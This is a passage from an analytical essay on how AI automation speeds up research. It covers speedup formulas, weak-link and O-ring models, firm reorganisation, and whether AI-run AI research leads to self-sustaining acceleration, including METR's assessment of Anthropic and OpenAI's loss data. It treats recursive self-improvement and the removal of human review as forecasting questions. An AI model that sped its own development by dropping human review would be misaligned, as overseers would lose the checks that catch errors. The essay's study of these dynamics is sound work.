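While people do half the work, making AI faster hardly helps. But if AI is very fast, the speedup grows faster and faster as *f* rises steadily. If AI started from zero and took over another ten percentage points of the work each year, the pace would double over the first five years, then rise from 5 to 10 times the original in the ninth year alone.

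Part of this acceleration comes from the choice of measure. Each of those yearly steps saves 100 hours on a project that used to take 1,000. But when a project needs 100 hours of people's time instead of 200, the same people can finish twice as many projects.

The share *f* is measured in working time, so automating many tasks may add little to it if they were all quick ones. Checking also counts as human time. If people spend three minutes checking each hour's worth of delegated work, their output can rise at most 20-fold, even if AI does everything else instantly.

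### When more of one task can't replace another

The speedup formula assumes that a project needs its steps in fixed proportions, so extra code can't make up for a missing experiment. Economists often use a more general production function, with a constant elasticity of substitution σ:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i\, Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *Y* is total output, *Yᵢ* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, and αᵢ is the task's weight. The elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another. At 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task is enough for unlimited output. Below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite as long as the amount of any one task is finite.

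Estimates of uplift depend heavily on the elasticity, σ. Kwa's formula assumes that σ equals 1, so if coding is half the work, eight times as much code yields 2.8 times the output. If σ is one half, the same increase in code yields only 1.8 times the output, and no amount of code could more than double output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3 for the American economy. They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *f* of costs, output is multiplied by

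$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise total output by less than 1%. Cognitive work as a whole is an estimated third of the economy, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth.

These results leave out what the freed workers do next. If they move to the remaining tasks, the exponent rises from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ) in the simplest version of the model, where people are equally productive at every task. When σ is zero, the exponent is 1 and the model gives 1/(1 − *f*), the speedup formula for instant AI.

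| Share of tasks automated | Freed workers add nothing, σ = 0.3 | Freed workers move, σ = 0 | Freed workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 |

At 90% automation, the gain is ten times as large if people can move to the remaining tasks. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the bottleneck is also weaker when workers move quickly to tasks that machines can't yet do. A research laboratory probably falls between the two extremes, because an analyst whose work AI has taken over can help plan experiments but may not judge them as well as an experienced principal investigator.

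### When one bad step spoils the rest

Weak links can also involve quality. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In his model, each of *n* tasks preserves a fraction *q* of the product's value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

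$$y = nB \, q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

where *B* is output per worker if everybody performs perfectly. Suppose nine tasks out of ten preserve 99% of the value and the tenth preserves 50%. The product keeps 46% of its full value. Perfecting the nine good tasks raises that only to 50%, while bringing the tenth up to 99% raises it to 90%. Quantity can't replace quality either: two mediocre chefs don't make up for one good one. By the same logic, a thousand well-run experiments on a badly chosen question may be worth very little.

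Kremer also considered work done in stages, where a late mistake wastes all the earlier work. In such work, the most reliable workers belong at the end. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. If people remain the more reliable judges of research, they would probably keep the final judgement longest.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas calls this the focus effect.

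Suppose a worker divides the day equally among four tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities, which equals one unit on a normal day. AI can do any of the tasks as well as the worker normally does. If it takes one, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37 units. If it takes two, output rises to 4 units. If AI costs the equivalent of 1.45 units per task, automating one task adds 1.37 units and loses money, but automating two adds 3 units for a cost of 2.9. As AI gradually improves or gets cheaper, the firm will therefore go straight from automating no tasks to automating two. Demirer and colleagues reach a similar result through a different mechanism, in which a whole chain of steps can pass to AI at once.

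The last task is different because once AI does the other three, the worker spends all day on it and does it four times as well as before. Handing it to an AI that only matches the worker's old standard would cut output by three quarters. This probably overstates the effect, because few tasks improve in proportion to the time spent on them. But it helps explain why people can become more valuable as AI takes over more of their work. Imas notes that the more than 870 AI tools approved for radiology in the United States assist radiologists without replacing them.

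But automating the last task saves the worker's entire wage. Imas compares two firms that could each automate a task for $10 million. The firm where 19 other tasks still need a person gains far less than the firm where none do. A reader of the essay concluded that firms may wait until the technology for the other 19 tasks exists elsewhere, then automate the last one and let the worker go almost overnight.

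Workers may also keep doing tasks that AI could do, because the practice makes them better at their other tasks. Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, shows that automating the first few of these linked tasks can then have little or no effect on output, while automating the rest has a larger effect. For example, a scientist might go on analysing some data by hand because knowing the instruments' errors helps her decide what to measure next. Once AI makes that decision too, she no longer has this reason to do the analysis herself.

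### Two forecasts from the same weak links

Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links limit explosive growth. They estimate that if American business had automated no further tasks after 1950, it would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth, even with existing machines still improving. The estimate falls to 57% if the elasticity, σ, is 0.1. It also relies on ChatGPT's assessment of which tasks businesses had automated and when, a method Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

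Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, though they describe the numbers as preliminary. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. This happens only once automation removes the last weak links, so it doesn't happen if some essential tasks always need people.

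The same model is therefore consistent with a long delay followed by a sudden acceleration in growth. Past growth is also a poor guide to whether that acceleration will come. In the simulation based on historical patterns, growth looks the same for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or eventually lose them all.

Critics mostly dispute how long the remaining human steps will limit growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects earlier automation to raise annual growth to at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of another version of the paper. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at their bottlenecks. He also suggests treating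 AI systems as digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, which would ease the shortage of human labour. Both objections are reasonable, but a bottleneck may persist despite attracting research because it is hard to remove.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives a reason to expect the last tasks to be automated slowly. In its model, machines learn from data, and even if they eventually take over everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks in the long run only as a power of time. For example, it might be 10% after 10 years, 5% after 20 and 2.5% after 40. If AI did its tasks instantly, the speedup formula would then give 10, 20 and 40, a steady climb with no sudden jump. If AI instead took over ten more percentage points of the tasks every year, the human share would be zero after ten years. The two paths look similar until AI does most of the work,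 so a forecast of sudden change depends on evidence about the last few tasks.

### Gradual within firms, sudden between them

How quickly people lose their roles also depends on whether they work alongside AI or compete with it. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which determines how well productivity holds up as a team grows. In its model, firms can hire from a fixed number of people or run any number of copies of an AI at a constant cost per copy.

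The paper works through two cases, both with AI that improves smoothly:

| | People and AI in one firm | Separate human and AI firms |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | AI's task skill, from 3 to 3.4 | AI's coordination, from 0.80 to 1.04 |
| What stays fixed | AI's coordination, at 0.96 | AI's task skill, at 4 |
| Human specialists employed | Fall continuously from 4.58 to 0 | Fall from 12 to 0 at once, near a coordination of 0.85 |

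The fraction of a specialist appears because the model treats labour as divisible. In the second case, human firms are unaffected until AI-only firms can undercut them, and then they all close.

To state the general condition, let *a*(λ) be the highest output per member that a team can reach when people make up a share λ of it and AI copies make up the rest. If the curve of *a* against λ bulges upwards (is concave), mixing people and AI has an advantage, and firms reduce the human share gradually. If the curve sags (is convex), mixing is a disadvantage, and firms are either all human or all AI. People then keep all their jobs as long as

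$$\frac{a(1)}{w} > \frac{a(0)}{r}$$

where *w* is the lowest wage they would accept and *r* is the cost of running one copy. They lose all of them when the inequality reverses. This is a break-even rule for whole firms. The result assumes that there is only one type of human worker and that firms can reach their preferred size. The sudden case also requires AI-only firms to be operating already.

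The curve tends to bulge when people and AI are good at different things, and to sag when whichever is better at the tasks also coordinates better. If AI gets better at coordinating, a bulge can turn into a sag, and employment would then decline gradually for a time before collapsing. Imas and colleagues add that near such a tipping point, the decisive improvement in coordination could be too small to show up on any benchmark.

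These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The distinction between existing and new organisations is still useful for research. Where AI runs the analyses and people supply the judgement, a laboratory has good reason to keep mixed teams and change them slowly. But a field could change much faster if new laboratories without human investigators produced better results for the same money, even if no existing laboratory reorganised quickly.

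### What happens when AI can fill the whole role

As long as some part of a principal investigator's job needs a person, the number of projects a laboratory can run depends on how many investigators it can hire, and each takes many years to train. Once AI can do the whole job, the laboratory can run more copies of the AI instead, and the limit becomes computing power.

The size of the resulting jump depends on how much of the role was still human just before. Imagine a laboratory with 20 investigators who can each oversee five projects, and enough computing power for 2,000 projects:

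| Share of the investigator's work that AI does | Projects that 20 people could oversee | Projects the laboratory can run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 100% | No limit | 2,000 |

If AI takes over the role a little at a time, the laboratory reaches its computing limit before the last human task is automated, so automating that task adds no projects. If AI goes from doing half of the role to all of it in one release, the number of projects rises tenfold. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much spare computing power the laboratory has and whether the remaining tasks are likely to be automated together. They might be, since choosing questions, judging results and stopping work on dead ends all seem to require the same judgement.

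When copies of an AI model have to work together, progress grows more slowly than the number of copies. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's estimates that the output of a group of AI agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. This understates their value, because a group can also finish sooner. Separate projects need less coordination, but copies of one model may all choose similar questions, just as they may miss the same errors.

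### Where the bottleneck moves next

When one weak link is removed, the next one limits progress. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, observed that growth may be limited by whatever is essential yet hard to improve. Jones (2026) develops the point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, noting that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. An AI principal investigator would remove that limit, and something else would then hold up the work, such as review, computing power or physical experiments.

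The speedup formula extends to any number of steps. If step *i* used to take a share *fᵢ* of the total time and now runs *sᵢ* times faster, then

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i}$$

Compare two hypothetical projects that each take 50 weeks:

| | Cell biology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, analysis and writing | 25 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Running experiments | 20 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Human review | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
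| Speedup if AI does the first row instantly | 2 | 5 |
| Speedup if AI also does the review instantly | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The same AI investigator would change machine learning far more than cell biology. Running more copies would not make the cells grow faster, though it would let the biologists run more projects at once if they had enough incubators. Choosing better experiments could reduce the number both fields need, but the formula leaves this out because it assumes a fixed list of steps. In machine learning, the experiments also use computing power, so more investigators would compete for the same chips.

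Human review is the easiest of these limits to remove and perhaps the riskiest to remove. If a laboratory's staff can read only 100 reports a year, producing 2,000 helps little unless AI judges most of them. The laboratory could switch to AI review immediately, without any improvement in the AI, and its output would appear to jump. Whether the number of useful findings also rose would depend on how many errors the human reviewers had been catching.

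Queues show what currently limits output. If finished analyses pile up waiting for a reader, further gains in AI's analytical skill will add little. If reviewers are idle and work is waiting for laboratory benches or chips, handing the remaining human decisions to AI will not increase output much.

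## Testing whether AI-run research speeds up further AI progress

Unlike other work that people hand to AI, AI research produces better AI, so an AI company can use each new model to help develop the next one. This feedback loop could be a tipping point, whereas break-even points, chains and weak links create only ordinary thresholds.

When AI is used to improve AI, a better model does research faster, but each improvement leaves ideas that are harder to find.

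### The condition for a tipping point

Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power, and let *R* be research effort. In a common economic model of innovation, software improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ measures how well research effort adds up. It is below 1 if researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as software advances. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software:

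$$g = A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$$

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on those chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and *g* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The ratio *r*, the feedback strength, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady. This is because *g* stays constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *R*^λ.

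The table compares a weak loop with a strong one. In both, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software takes six months, but β is 0.8 in the weak loop and 0.4 in the strong one.

| | Weak loop (*r* = 0.75) | Strong loop (*r* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 7.9 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth doubling | 9.1 months | 4.0 months |
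| Doublings in the first year | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Doublings in three years | 4.6 | 10.8 |

After three years, software is about 24 times as good in the weak loop and 1,800 times as good in the strong one. After one year, though, an observer could hardly tell them apart. Under the formula for the strong loop, software would also double infinitely many times within 46 months, which is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

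*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls growth like that of the strong loop "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems can accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because even fully automated research slows down if *r* is below 1.

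The derivation assumes that AI has already replaced the researchers. Until then, a software improvement can help in two ways, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models separately. The improvement can let AI do more research on the same chips, and it can shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. If those tasks limit the overall pace of research, extra copies of the AI add little, and most of the benefit has to come from shrinking that share.

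### Estimates of the feedback strength

Since the feedback strength *r* is a ratio of two growth rates, researchers can estimate it from historical data. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run the best algorithms at a fixed level of accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. In that field, *r* was above 1 if research effort took longer than 15 months to double.

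Eth and Davidson concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts *r* above 1. If so, the first AI able to do all of a company's research could lead to much better AI within months, even without new chips.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. It leaves out new abilities, such as ChatGPT's ability to hold a conversation, because they are harder to measure than efficiency, and this makes *r* look too low. Counting only researchers makes *r* look too high, because their computing power also grew and probably contributed to the progress. An earlier study by Erdil and colleagues also found that *r* could exceed 1, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes that study's evidence as imperfect and mixed.

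### Whether experiments hold back the loop

AI researchers test ideas by training models, and a million automated researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, here between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu worked out when growth becomes explosive if the number of chips stays fixed. In terms of *r*, their conditions are:

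| How labour and computing power combine | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Careful thought can replace experiments (σ above 1) | *r* > 1 |
| In between (σ = 1), with computing power contributing a share γ | (1 − γ)*r* > 1 |
| Thought can't replace experiments (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

If labour and computing power contribute equally, *r* has to exceed 2, so the strong loop in the earlier example would slow down. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

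One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages, it is substituting computing power for labor. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

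But the experiments that matter may be those close in size to the company's largest models, and these became more expensive as models grew. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra labour without extra experiments produces no progress.

The data, which consist of 27 yearly observations, can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that if the ratio changed much over the years, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

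Eth and Davidson's main reply to the compute objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size. It works less well if they need near-frontier experiments, because the same algorithms also make the frontier models more powerful. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms therefore don't change the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run.

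The time needed to train each new model could also slow the loop. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs, but an efficiency gain used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

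The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Analysis | Progress since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

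The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in a single year. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how they relate to wider real-world ability. METR also notes that the best models are approaching the maximum score on a growing number of Anthropic's benchmarks.

Data from public models alone left open the possibility that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that internal data on unreleased models rule this out, and that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

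METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, an 80% share means that AI adds 0.72 times the old pace and other factors add 0.18 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

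Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these judgements, because METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

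METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggested a third, that Anthropic's speedup could come from the same improvement in training that OpenAI made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's pace didn't double until late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's speedup.

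This explanation fits the public scores and METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI now causes most of the acceleration, but METR's reasons are redacted.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Suppose software improvements and extra computing power each normally supply half of progress. If progress doubles and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software research, output rises only as the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour.

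Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times. Her guess is about 10 times after accounting for the easier ideas that months of faster progress have used up. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

These figures are far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026, which he based on how much code engineers produced. Under the same assumptions, an uplift of 2.5 would make software improve 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it. The uplift may have grown between spring and October, but the true acceleration may also be nearer 1.3 than 2. Staff reports are weak evidence for the higher figure because people in other studies have often overestimated how much AI helped them.

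### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Less than six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Naam cites Cunningham and colleagues' model for his chart of the loop's strength, but their own rough calculation puts the loop much closer to sustaining itself than his chart does. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of productivity gains, they estimated that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to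 sustain itself.

If the time horizon doubles every five index points, a gain of 15% per point would double research productivity each time the horizon doubles. A gain of 9% per point would raise it by about 54%. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

METR's findings bear on some of Naam's premises more than others:

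| Naam's premise | What METR's assessment adds |
|---|---|
| There are no signs of acceleration | Contradicts it for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, though a doubled pace is not a runaway one |
| Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources | Weakens it, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute |
| Progress gets harder as ideas run out | Weakens it for the next year, since METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but the evidence is redacted |
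| Real research is harder than benchmarks | Leaves it standing, because the estimate of acceleration comes from benchmarks |

His final premise, that the loop is too weak, depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models add research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour. If he is right, calculations based on earlier data will understate the loop's strength.

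On the second stage, Davidson argues that a doubled pace rules out the strictest version of the compute objection. If progress could never outpace computing power, more labour would have made little difference, because computing power had not started growing faster. This also counts against Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero. But experiments could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may work only at scales that companies have not yet reached. Davidson changed his view of this stage only slightly and thinks either outcome is still possible.

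Naam replied in November that Anthropic should publish the redacted evidence, and called its secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. His complaint is fair, because anyone recalculating the strength of the loop would need the redacted estimates of algorithmic progress.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published more. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Models learn to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

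$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i$$

OpenAI measured its models' loss, where lower means better prediction, on part of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

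*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits METR's trend lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

The timing fits a feedback loop, since AI agents had begun to do much of the companies' coding, but it could also reflect a backlog of human research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the company would then have been able to scale up quickly several times, using chips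 it had been unable to use well before.

The long flat stretch before 2026 supports gw's account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. OpenAI's gains in that period came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Because loss had been improving so slowly, any recovery looks like a huge acceleration. Mowshowitz also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Some of OpenAI's models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score, and the sample of code was small.

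A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss also doesn't mean that capability is improving seven times as fast. The capability indices show no matching break in trend. On 5 December, METR hypothesised that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could predict text much better than its predecessor and still gain less from thinking for longer.

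The day before, Anthropic's chief science officer had responded with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss does not capture much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, and wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated their training compute.

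If Kaplan is right, software research matters more than Cotra's example assumes. If software normally supplied 90% of progress instead of half, for example, doubling overall progress would require software to improve only 2.1 times as fast, which would take about 4.5 times the labour instead of nine. That result is closer to Kwa's estimate but still differs from it.

However, Kaplan's account does not resolve the compute objection. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may use few operations to train its final model after using many more on the experiments that made such efficient training possible.

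### Telling faster progress from self-sustaining acceleration

AI can speed up research without crossing the tipping point. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But meeting the threshold at one time doesn't show that the pace will keep rising, which depends on *r*.

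Full automation would bring a large speedup even if the feedback loop is weak. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast without any further acceleration. Suppose automation cuts the doubling time of software from six months to two, and that *r* is then 0.75. Each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, but the pace takes 27 months to fall back to its old level, by which time software is more than 200 times as good. A fading loop could therefore still change the world a great deal, and for its first year it would look much like one that sustains itself.

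Progress can also accelerate for a while in a weak loop because AI is still taking over tasks from people. This source of acceleration ends once AI has taken over nearly all of them. The clearest test would be to check, after that point, whether each doubling of software takes less time than the last even though the company adds no staff or chips. Algorithmic efficiency suits this test because it has natural units. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. But efficiency at matching an old model may not improve at the same rate as efficiency at the frontier.

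No company is likely to stop buying chips just to run the test, so forecasters will need indirect evidence, such as how the trends change over the next year. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along the new, steeper line. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog. A strong loop would make both trends even steeper, although rapid automation in a weak loop could also do this temporarily.

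The relation between uplift and pace is more informative. Because ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour to sustain a faster pace. If its researchers' uplift goes from 10 to 20 but progress stays at twice the old rate, diminishing returns are cancelling out the gains. If progress also speeds up, and computing power and staff grow no faster than before, the feedback loop is getting stronger. A growing backlog of ideas waiting for chips would suggest that computing power is the bottleneck.

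Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish three kinds of data that would help test whether AI is speeding up its own progress: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI systems, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. A feedback loop could speed up progress in the narrow abilities but not the broad ones, so evidence that AI is improving AI faster would not show that it can choose good research questions in other fields.

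## Estimating how fast people and organisations follow

An AI company can start using a new model in its own research within days. Hospitals, universities and most businesses take much longer, partly because people wait to see what others do. Use can therefore lag behind capability for years, but it can also catch up quickly, because each person who switches gives others another reason to switch.

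### Adoption that depends on other people

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how small differences determine whether such waiting ends. In his model, each person acts only after a certain number of others have. That number is the person's threshold, unlike a capability threshold, which is a level of AI skill.

Suppose 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join and the riot would end there. Newspapers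 would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the average threshold rose only from 49.50 to 49.51.

In general, let *r*ₜ be the share of people who have joined by round *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose threshold is *x* or lower. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the process stops at the first *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25%. When their standard deviation was just under 12.2 percentage points, about 6% of people joined. Just above that figure, nearly everyone did.

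The same arithmetic shows how steady improvement in AI could lead to sudden adoption. Suppose that better AI gradually lowers the personal thresholds of the laboratories in a field, and that these follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points:

| Average threshold | Share of laboratories that end up adopting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 3% |
| 36% | 8% |
| 35% | Nearly all |

Once the average reaches 35%, AI doesn't have to improve further, but adoption still takes time to spread. If laboratories check every three months what the others are doing, 12% have adopted AI after two and a half years and about 22% after five. Fifteen months later, 97% have. An observer in the fifth year could easily conclude that AI would remain a minority practice.

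A survey of average attitudes is therefore a poor guide to adoption. It would be more useful to ask each laboratory how many others would have to let AI lead projects before it did the same. It also matters which other laboratories each one watches. Granovetter gives the example of someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 people out of 100 rioting. If this person counts friends double, and 15 of 20 friends have joined, the share looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

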